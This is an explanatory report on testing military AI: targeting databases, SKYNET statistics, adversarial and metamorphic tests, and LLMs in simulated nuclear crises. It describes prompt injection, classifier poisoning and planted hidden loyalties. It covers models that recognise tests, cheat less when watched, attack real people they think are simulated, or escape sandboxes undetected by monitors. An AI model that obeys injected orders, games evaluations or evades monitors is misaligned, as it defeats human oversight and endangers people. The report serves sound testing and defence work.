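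To measure Lavender's recall as well, the army would have needed a list of militants compiled without the program's help, which is hard to obtain. In 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a presentation about a tool that Human Rights Watch believes was Lavender or used the same technology (*Questions and Answers*, 2024). The tool learned from data on some people labelled as suspected militants and many with no label. Engineers use this method when they have few confirmed examples, but testers cannot reliably count false positives among the unlabelled people, because some may be unidentified militants.

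The Israeli military rejects much of this account. The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called the system "simply a database", not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition.

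The 2023 presentation is hard to reconcile with the first of these claims. The officer described ranking people by their resemblance to known militants and choosing a threshold, though he also stressed that people make the decisions. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems. The Israeli military has not published the sample or its results.

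The military says a wrong entry would lead to an inquiry before any strike. If so, the 10 per cent is the error rate before analysts intervened. But if checks often took about 20 seconds, as the officers say, most of those errors could have gone uncorrected before a strike.

### SKYNET's seven couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had even less to test with when it tried to find al-Qaeda couriers from mobile phone records in Pakistan. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked slides dated June 2012, describes an experiment with seven known courier phones. Analysts removed one phone at a time, trained a model to distinguish the other six from ordinary phones, and checked whether it could find the seventh. For comparison, they used 100,000 randomly chosen phones and assumed that none belonged to a target.

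With the threshold set so that the model missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones. Analysts then added training data from phone numbers in intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

A hundred thousand random phones are enough to measure false alarms at a fixed threshold, as long as few of them belong to couriers, but seven couriers are far too few to measure recall. If the model found four of the seven, the 95 per cent interval for recall runs from 18 to 90 per cent. Even finding all seven would have ruled out only a recall below 65 per cent. The false-alarm rate is also less certain than it looks, because the couriers' scores determined the threshold, and seven different couriers could have moved that threshold considerably.

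The statistician Patrick Ball made a related objection in Grothoff and Porup (2016), *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*. He argued that there were too few known positives and that the model would miss couriers who behaved differently from those in its training data. He also warned that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the records it was trained on. The slides show that analysts avoided this for the couriers by holding each one out in turn. But Grothoff and Porup report that the seven couriers came from one known cluster, so finding the seventh from the other six was easier than finding a courier with no connection to them.

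The analysts also ran the model on about 55 million phones. The press drew several different totals from the two false-alarm rates:

| Calculation | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.18% of 55 million phones | 99,000 |
| 0.008% of 55 million phones | 4,400 |
| 0.008% of Pakistan's whole population, about 192 million | about 15,000 |

Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) correctly paired the 0.18 per cent rate with 99,000 people. SiliconANGLE (2016) paired the same number with the 0.008 per cent rate, which overstated the number of people more than twentyfold. For the lower rate, 4,400 is a better estimate than Grothoff and Porup's 15,000, because the analysts had not scanned the whole population.

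Even 4,400 false alarms would far outnumber the real couriers. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers and the model found half of them, its precision would be about 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent at the higher false-alarm rate. The computer scientist George Danezis pointed out that precision would be better if the NSA applied the model only to people already close to known suspects, since a larger share of them would be couriers.

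The slides do not show that anyone died because of these scores. They describe the results as preliminary, and couriers are often more useful to intelligence agencies as leads than as targets. The analysts were encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, against fewer than one expected by chance. That suggests the model had found some pattern of interest, but the other 479 phones are unexplained, and surveillance does not prove that someone is a courier. One of the highest scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose reporting took him to the places where couriers travelled. The NSA would have needed nearly 100 confirmed couriers, ideally from many unconnected groups, to measure a recall of about 50 per cent to within ten percentage points either way.

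## Behavioural tests for learned models and language models

Testers can use the zero-failure rule to estimate an upper limit on how often a system fails on cases like those in their sample. To find out how it fails, they have to choose inputs likely to break it. The Department of Defense's manual lists differential and fuzz testing among its methods for operational tests, and calls for testers to measure robustness against adversarial inputs, which an opponent designs to cause an error. Testers could run these tests and three related ones on the launcher program.

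| Test | Input | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Differential | The same images for the full model and for the compressed copy on the drone | The two copies disagree |
| Fuzz | Image files with random damage, such as missing rows | The program crashes, or finds a launcher in the static |
| Negative | Something it should reject, such as a black frame from a covered lens | It reports a launcher |
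| Metamorphic | An image of a launcher on sand, and a copy with grass in place of the sand | The answers differ |
| Adversarial | A launcher in a paint pattern that someone calculated to lower its score | The program reports nothing |
| Red team | Anything a team playing the enemy can devise | Operators approve a strike on a decoy |

### Breaking an image classifier

A differential test compares two programs that should give the same answer. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small computer, and the manual tells testers to consider how this affects performance. If the full and compressed copies disagree on 120 of 10,000 images, one of them must be wrong each time, and an analyst has to examine only those 120. But both copies were trained on the same sandy pictures, so they will usually both make that mistake. A detector from another supplier, trained on different images, is more likely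 to expose it.

In fuzz testing, a tool generates large numbers of random or damaged inputs and runs the program on each. In negative testing, people write inputs that the program should reject. In a targeting program, a confident answer to a meaningless input is more dangerous than a crash, because a crash is easy to notice and the answer looks like any other. NORAD's false alert of June 1980 came from a faulty chip that put twos into the missile counts. Engineers could have learned beforehand how the displays would handle such messages by sending them test data with corrupted counts.

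Metamorphic testing helps when testers have few labelled images. They change an image in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, then compare the answers before and after. If f is the program, x the image and T a change that should make no difference, the program passes when

f(T(x)) = f(x)

*Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that if testers flip an image, the label should stay the same and the box around the object should move to a position they can calculate. Testers do not need to know whether the original image contained a launcher, so they can also use unlabelled pictures from other collections, an advantage that *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) describes.

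*Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring* (2020) reports an experiment in which three image classifiers misrecognised 23 per cent of pictures after changes to the whole image and 39 per cent after changes to objects. Newer classifiers would probably do better. The rates also depend on how drastic the changes are, since even an analyst could not find a launcher if testers zoomed out far enough. Testers and users therefore have to agree on which changes are fair. Passing these tests still does not show that a program is useful, because a program that never reports a launcher would pass them all.

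An enemy will look for the most damaging change. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper partly from the Pentagon's AI office, warn that subtle changes to pixels can fool an image classifier. A simplified calculation shows how changes too small to see can be enough. Suppose an image has a million pixels, the program scores it at 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. If a slight change to one pixel moves the score by 0.0000004, then changing every pixel in whichever direction lowers the score moves it by

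1,000,000 × 0.0000004 = 0.4

The score falls to 0.4 and the launcher disappears from the operator's screen. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about √1,000,000 × 0.0000004 = 0.0004, so a fuzz test could run for months without finding the weakness. A tester with the model's weights can calculate which way to change each pixel, while one with only the outputs must search by trial and error, which takes many more attempts.

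An enemy would need access to the video link to change individual pixels. A painted pattern or printed net is a more practical threat, though it is harder to design because it has to work from many distances and angles. Testers should photograph such patterns on a real vehicle as well as pasting them onto stored images. Even 299 successes with ordinary launchers would not show how the system handles a launcher painted with such a pattern, and the enemy could paint it on every launcher it owns.

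A red team can combine these methods with others, such as decoys and forged reports. Kapusta and colleagues describe how separate inspections can miss an attack of this kind. A cyber team checks the software for familiar vulnerabilities but ignores altered sensor data, while a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Both then approve a robot that a misleading input could send into an unsafe manoeuvre. The DoD (2026) guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems recommends adversarial testing. A red team may fail to find an attack because it had only a week and no access to the weights, so the test report should state how much time and access the team had.

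### Advice with no single right answer

Testers can check whether an image contains a launcher, but an officer who asks a language model how to respond to an enemy missile test could receive several defensible answers. This is becoming a practical problem for testers. Tucker (2026) reported on one such product in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The US test manual excludes generative AI, so testers of these products have to borrow many of their methods from research.

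A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different advice. Testers can measure this variation by repeating the question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each. On questions about escalation in a crisis, all five answers matched for 43 per cent of prompts. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

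A model that gives its usual answer 85 per cent of the time will give that answer in all five runs of a test only 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). Five runs are also too few to find rare bad advice. Testers would need 59 runs without a reckless recommendation to be 95 per cent confident that the model makes one less than 5 per cent of the time.

Rewording a prompt is the equivalent of a metamorphic test for text. Jensen and colleagues cite Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that rewording a crisis prompt changed the models' decisions. They also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when instructed to reason in Japanese. In their own benchmark, Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about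 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, with no significant change for the other five models. Testers have to decide which changes should affect the advice, since a threat to the state's survival arguably should and a synonym should not.

Decision aids often work from records supplied with the question. If a model has to assess a building, for example, testers can control the records it receives, so part of the test has a right answer even if the final recommendation has none.

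| Records | An answer that passes |
|---|---|
| A nine-year-old entry listing a barracks | Gives the entry's age and asks for confirmation |
| The same entry, then a recent one listing a school | Relies on the recent entry and reports the conflict |
| The same two entries in reverse order | Gives the same assessment |
| Two entries with the same date, one listing a barracks and one a school | Reports the conflict and treats neither entry as settled |
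| An entry that includes an order to treat the building as cleared for attack | Does not follow the order, and points it out |

The trick in the last row is prompt injection, a form of adversarial input. An enemy could use it without any access to the model by planting text where intelligence officers will collect it. A failure in the second row could be a fluent paragraph that calls the building a barracks and never mentions the school.

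Testers should also ask the model for facts that the records do not contain, such as the number of guards at the building. If the model gives any number, it fails the question. Testers need to mix these questions with answerable ones, since a model that always declined to answer would otherwise get a perfect score.

Testers can measure how often a model guesses by taking the questions it failed to answer correctly and calculating the share to which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The questions should come from the kind of records the model will use in service, because it may guess more or less often on those than on general knowledge.

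A buyer also needs to know how many questions each model got right. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly at 60 per cent of the rest, giving 18 wrong answers and leaving 12 questions unanswered. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly at 10 per cent of the rest, giving 6 wrong answers and leaving 54 unanswered. As with a detector's threshold, the buyer has to judge whether wrong answers or unanswered questions do more harm.

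For the recommendation itself, testers have to rely on expert judgement. Several experts should score the answers separately, against written criteria, without knowing which came from the model and which from human staff. Testers can then measure how far the experts agree, for example with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If alpha is low, the panel's average score is weak evidence about the model. Even close colleagues can disagree. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options, the two experts who had written the scenarios compared 40 of the resulting proposals with each model's usual answer. Both saw a match in 20 cases, but they disagreed on another 8. A panel should also include people who will use the tool because,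 as CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) warns, technical measures of a system may not reflect how it performs in operations.

### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models play nations in a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and their behaviour followed no predictable pattern. In rare cases the games ended in nuclear use. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' answers changed with details of the scenario.

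A later benchmark, also described in the 2025 paper, tested models on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were especially aggressive when they played the United States.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games in which three models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received descriptions of them without numbers. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns.

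| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 12 games against its rivals and both sides of one game against itself, so the percentages in the last column represent none, one and two cases out of 14. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents. Only Gemini chose all-out war. Claude had no cases, but 14 trials are only enough to rule out rates above 19 per cent.

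GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios also differed, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have judged GPT-5.2 cautious. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing.

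Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice in a simpler form. Each model read a scenario and chose one option from a randomly ordered list. The share of escalation answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, and nearly all of these were threats. That share averaged 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States, the lowest of the nine states. This contrasts with the earlier benchmark's finding about models playing the United States. The two studies used different models, scenarios and options, so their results may not conflict, but a buyer could hardly have predicted one from the other.

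Claude's results raise a similar doubt. Claude Sonnet 4 reached tactical nuclear use in most of Payne's games, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in Jensen's benchmark. Both the model version and the task differed. Payne's models commanded a country that could lose, and every game produced a winner. Jensen's models gave a single recommendation, which had no consequences for them. Neither task closely resembles a staff officer questioning a model over several hours, with colleagues who can object.

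Jensen and colleagues accept much of this objection. They had no human answers for comparison, and they describe their multiple-choice format as a simple test that does not approximate real use. When they added "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others, often to combine options or attach conditions. They recommend testing the configured system separately, because its instructions, documents and tools may change its behaviour. An armed force could do this with its own scenarios and put the same questions to its human planners.

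The inconsistency between runs is harder to dismiss as an effect of the game. Some variety is useful if an officer wants ideas, but advice that alternates between a nuclear threat and restraint is a poor basis for a decision in any setting.

### Models that recognise a test

Simulations have a further weakness if a model can tell that they are simulations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The newest commercial model from each developer did best. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also tell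 when they were being tested.

On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

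Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling models that their task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53. Peralice calls the result tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

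Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose of the test and naming a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A test score can therefore be too high or too low. It could be too low, for instance, if a model takes more risks because it treats the consequences as unreal.

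Developers do not always publish enough to show how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic found internal signs in 43 per cent of its audit records that awareness of a test had shaped one of Mythos 5.2's choices. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little indication of how those choices changed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

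For an accepting authority, the danger is that more trials will not correct the error. Suppose a model fails 0.1 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 5 per cent of the time when it does not. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests but takes only 10 per cent of real tasks for tests, its failure rate will be:

- in testing, 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.6%
- in service, 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 5% ≈ 4.5%

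A thousand trials would estimate the 0.6 per cent more precisely and reveal nothing about the 4.5 per cent.

A model may also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. A military decision aid could make the same mistake in a real crisis, which would look much like the simulated ones it had seen. The opposite error occurred at NORAD in 1979, when computers presented a simulated attack as real.

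### Realistic inputs and monitoring in service

Testers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took tasks from the institute's own use of a coding tool and reran them in a test environment. An armed force could reuse old staff requests, with their abbreviations and typing errors, and use the method of Li and colleagues to check whether the model can still distinguish them from live ones. But the case study cautions that a high-stakes task may reveal the test whatever testers do, because models seldom receive such tasks in ordinary use.

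Testers can also run the model on real requests as they arrive, without showing its advice to commanders, and have experts compare that advice with what the staff recommended. This tests the model on real inputs, but in peacetime these will include few of the decisions that matter most.

After acceptance, monitors can look for mistakes and unauthorised actions by examining what a system does and writes, as UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains. The institute's December results show that monitors can miss such actions. Testers had models try to break out of a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in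 about 16 per cent of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. AISI still considers monitoring this reasoning worthwhile, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

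A model can recommend the wrong building in one sentence, with no suspicious sequence of actions for a monitor to detect. For a decision aid, the monitor should therefore check the content of the advice. Conventional software could confirm that every record the model cites exists and search the database for a newer entry on the same building. These checks would catch advice based on an outdated record, whether or not the model had classified the request as a test.

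## Looking inside the model

Testers who examine how the launcher program reaches its answers might discover that it relies on sand without first guessing which input would expose this. "Interpretability" covers three ways of doing so.

| Kind | What a tester does | What comes out | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Reads the rules and works through cases by hand | The full reasons for every answer | Acceptance, and operators in service |
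| Added explanation | Runs a separate method on one answer from an opaque model | A heat map, a list of influential words or a sentence | Finding recurring faults before acceptance; its value to operators is disputed |
| Study of internal parts | Records parts of the network, changes them or switches them off | Descriptions of what the parts respond to and affect | Acceptance and investigations; too slow for most operators |

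### Models that people can read

Suppose a program nominates buildings for attack by adding up points. A record of a barracks is worth 4 points, military vehicles seen that week are worth 2, and a record of a school subtracts 3. The program nominates any building with at least 4 points. An official reading these rules can see, without running a test, that they have a fault. A barracks record is enough to nominate a building, however old the record is. An operator in service can check the same sum.

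Readable models suit decisions based on a few recorded facts. They are harder to build for images, because an image consists of millions of pixel values, and nobody can write a short rule that identifies a launcher from them. A supplier could train a network to detect wheels, tubes and cabs, and then combine its outputs with a readable rule, but the network itself would still be opaque.

### A heat map of the launcher program

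Most explanations that suppliers add to image classifiers are heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that affected the answer most. In an invented example, the launcher program gives a picture of a launcher on sand a score of 0.90, against a threshold of 0.50. A tester divides the picture into 100 squares and covers every square with grey, one at a time, running the program again each time and recording how far the score falls.

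Covering any one of the 12 squares that contain the launcher lowers the score by about 0.01, and covering any one of the 30 squares of sand around it lowers the score by about 0.02. The sand is therefore brighter than the launcher on the map. The tester then covers each region completely. The score is 0.35 with the sand hidden and 0.80 with the launcher hidden, so the program would still report a launcher when none was visible.

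One picture could be a fluke, so the tester should make maps for a sample of pictures. The maps help the tester choose a behavioural test to confirm the suspicion, such as showing the program launchers on grass. If the program fails, the authority can send it back for retraining or restrict it to deserts.

This method needs only the program's scores. Other maps show how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and making them requires the weights. A related method, LIME, makes small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the resulting answers. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of the field, finds that such methods suit developers better than end users, partly because LIME's output contains technical terms and mathematical expressions.

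### Why a convincing map can be wrong

The program that produces a heat map may not be measuring what it appears to measure. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that some popular methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor its training data. They likened these methods to edge detection, which traces outlines in a picture without using a classifier.

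Their checks are simple enough for an acceptance team to repeat. In the first, described in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the tester replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so the map should change greatly. With one common method, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the map throughout. In the other check, the tester trains a network on randomly shuffled labels, which give it nothing meaningful to learn, and sees whether the maps still highlight the features that would matter for the real task.

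*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested fully passed both checks. Many produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that could do no better than guess. In some cases, the maps from before and after randomisation looked very similar, although a numerical comparison detected a difference.

For the launcher program, a faulty map of this kind would be worse than no map. A vehicle on plain sand has the sharpest edges in the picture, so a method that only traces edges would highlight the launcher even if the program was relying on the sand. The tester would then conclude that the program was using the vehicle to identify launchers, and approve it.

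Later methods have done better. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports maps that passed both the random-weights check and a stricter test, in which researchers removed the highlighted pixels from the training images and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell steeply, which suggests that the removed pixels carried the information. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the random-weights check to a newer type of image classifier, and the maps changed considerably, as they should. But these checks are a minimum standard, because a map can pass them and still show only where the evidence lies in a picture, not how the model used it.

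### DARPA's experiments with users

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested this in a four-year programme on explainable AI that began in 2017. About 12,700 people took part in its user studies, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by the programme's last manager, Turek. Participants preferred systems that gave explanations, but the effort of interpreting an explanation could make them perform worse.

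*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) describes a study that came close to an acceptance test. Eighteen people watched three programs play a simple video game and judged whether the programs were useful. The programs looked skilful, but the researchers knew that removing a single enemy from the game could make a program play much worse. Some participants saw explanations, including how much the current situation differed from those in the program's training and how the program would do in slightly altered games.

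On a five-point scale, participants who saw explanations gave an average "acceptance" score of 4.02, compared with 2.67 for those who did not. The score was based mainly on questions about whether the display helped them understand how the program would perform. But participants who saw explanations were only slightly better at predicting its performance. Neither that difference nor the gain in trust, from 2.6 to 3.32, was statistically significant. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real improvement in prediction, but its results give officials a reason to test operators' understanding instead of asking them about it.

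A larger experiment, reported in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), compared types of explanation by having 124 people watch a program choose which quarter of a game map to attack. One group saw heat maps, another saw bars showing the rewards the program predicted, a third saw both, and a fourth saw no explanation. Only the group that saw both described the program's reasoning significantly better than the group with no explanation. Participants' predictions of the program's next move varied widely in every group and showed no evidence of improving over 14 decisions.

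The same team had much more success after it changed how people used the explanations. It adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which soldiers compare what should have happened with what did happen. Participants predicted the program's move, watched it, looked at the explanation and wrote down why they thought the program had acted as it did. People who followed this routine reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for those who had the same explanations but no routine. They also found more of the program's ten known faults, and a larger share of their reports were correct. An acceptance team could easily copy this routine, though it takes more time than an operator would have during an attack.

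*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports another DARPA-funded study, in which players of the strategy game StarCraft 2 were given a deliberately flawed AI helper. It performed badly in about a third of the attacks, for instance whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. After a guided tutorial with explanations, players were better at choosing when to use the helper, and some lured enemies away from the corner where it failed. But wrong beliefs were hard to change, and some players rejected correct explanations because no human would have failed in that way.

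### Explanations and wrong advice

A targeting operator has to decide whether a particular recommendation is wrong, often without having seen the same fault before. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of judgment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test.

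Earlier studies had usually paired people with a much more accurate program. In one, people detected 51 per cent of fake hotel reviews correctly on their own and about 75 per cent with AI help, but the program alone scored 87 per cent. The explanations may have helped only by persuading people to follow the more accurate program. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the program and people were about equally accurate, so that people gained nothing by following it blindly.

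For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the program 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when the program showed only its answer and its confidence, and 88 per cent when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. That difference was not significant, and the other two tasks gave the same result. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

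Overall accuracy can hide this harm, as an invented example shows. A program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 840 are right.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice stopped | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 798 of 840 (95%) | 64 of 160 (40%) | 862 |
| With explanations | 815 of 840 (97%) | 48 of 160 (30%) | 863 |

The catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that operators stop, has fallen by a quarter, and operators now act on 16 more wrong recommendations. If the program nominates targets, that means 16 more strikes on the wrong place. An evaluator who looked only at the last column would miss this, because the figures there are unchanged.

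For book reviews, however, highlighting the words behind the program's answer raised people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the program was wrong. Most of those mistakes were easy to spot, and the researchers suggest that participants learned to rely on the program less. The researchers also showed participants the case for the second-best answer whenever the program's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with doubtful advice less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because it is easier to suspect that an answer is wrong than to find the right one.

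Turek's slides appear to contradict these results, since one of their main conclusions is that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. The type of error may account for much of the difference. The StarCraft helper failed in a fixed pattern, which a player could learn and then avoid. The errors in the reviews were separate mistakes, each on a different text. If this is right, explanations are better at revealing a recurring fault to a tester than at alerting an operator to a single bad recommendation. Confirming this would take an experiment with both kinds of error in the same task.

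Military operators might also differ from online recruits. They know more about the subject, but they seldom get immediate feedback after every answer, as Bansal's participants did. Their confidence is not a reliable sign that an explanation has worked. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people used explanations to work out what goal a game-playing program was pursuing, and their average confidence was only very weakly related to their accuracy.

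### Audits for planted flaws

Researchers study a network's internal parts to find out what the model has learned before anyone relies on it. They can measure how well this works by planting a flaw in a model and asking an auditor to find it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 language models in *AuditBench*. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, which the researchers had trained it not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated the audit 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

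| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many generated questions, with the start of the model's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Changes to internal activity intended to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools did not look inside the model, but they needed more access than a normal chat window provides, which a tester would have to obtain from the supplier. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised average success from 40 to 47 per cent with some of the easier models, but hardly helped with models that had learned their behaviour from demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent could fail to make good use of useful evidence that a tool produced.

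These rates are too low for a clean audit to be reassuring. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and that an audit finds 58 per cent of flaws and never raises a false alarm. The audit would pass 42 flawed models and 900 sound ones, so about 4.5 per cent of the models that pass would be flawed, down from 10 per cent before the audit. A real auditor would also raise false alarms, which a test that allows ten guesses and includes only flawed models cannot measure.

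More capable auditors and newer tools may already do better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe another's internal activity in plain words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description that allows an accurate reconstruction probably contains real information about the activity. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method detected cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. That would help testers with models that behave differently under test. However, training did not directly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers checked the findings by other means.

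Comparing two versions of a model is another promising approach. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals and used the differences to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. An armed force could do the same when a supplier adapts an open model for military use, provided it has the weights of both versions.

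DARPA's programme had some success in detecting flaws planted in classifiers. An attacker can poison a classifier during training so that a small pattern in a picture, such as a coloured patch, causes a wrong answer. For a targeting program, the equivalent would be a painted mark that causes it to classify a launcher as a lorry. Turek reports that a person with an explanation tool identified poisoned classifiers better than the automated systems of September 2020 did alone.

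### Reading individual neurons

A neuron in a network is a unit that combines its inputs into one number. Researchers long doubted that they could understand a network by studying its neurons, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the mixed signals into clearer features, and studied those features instead.

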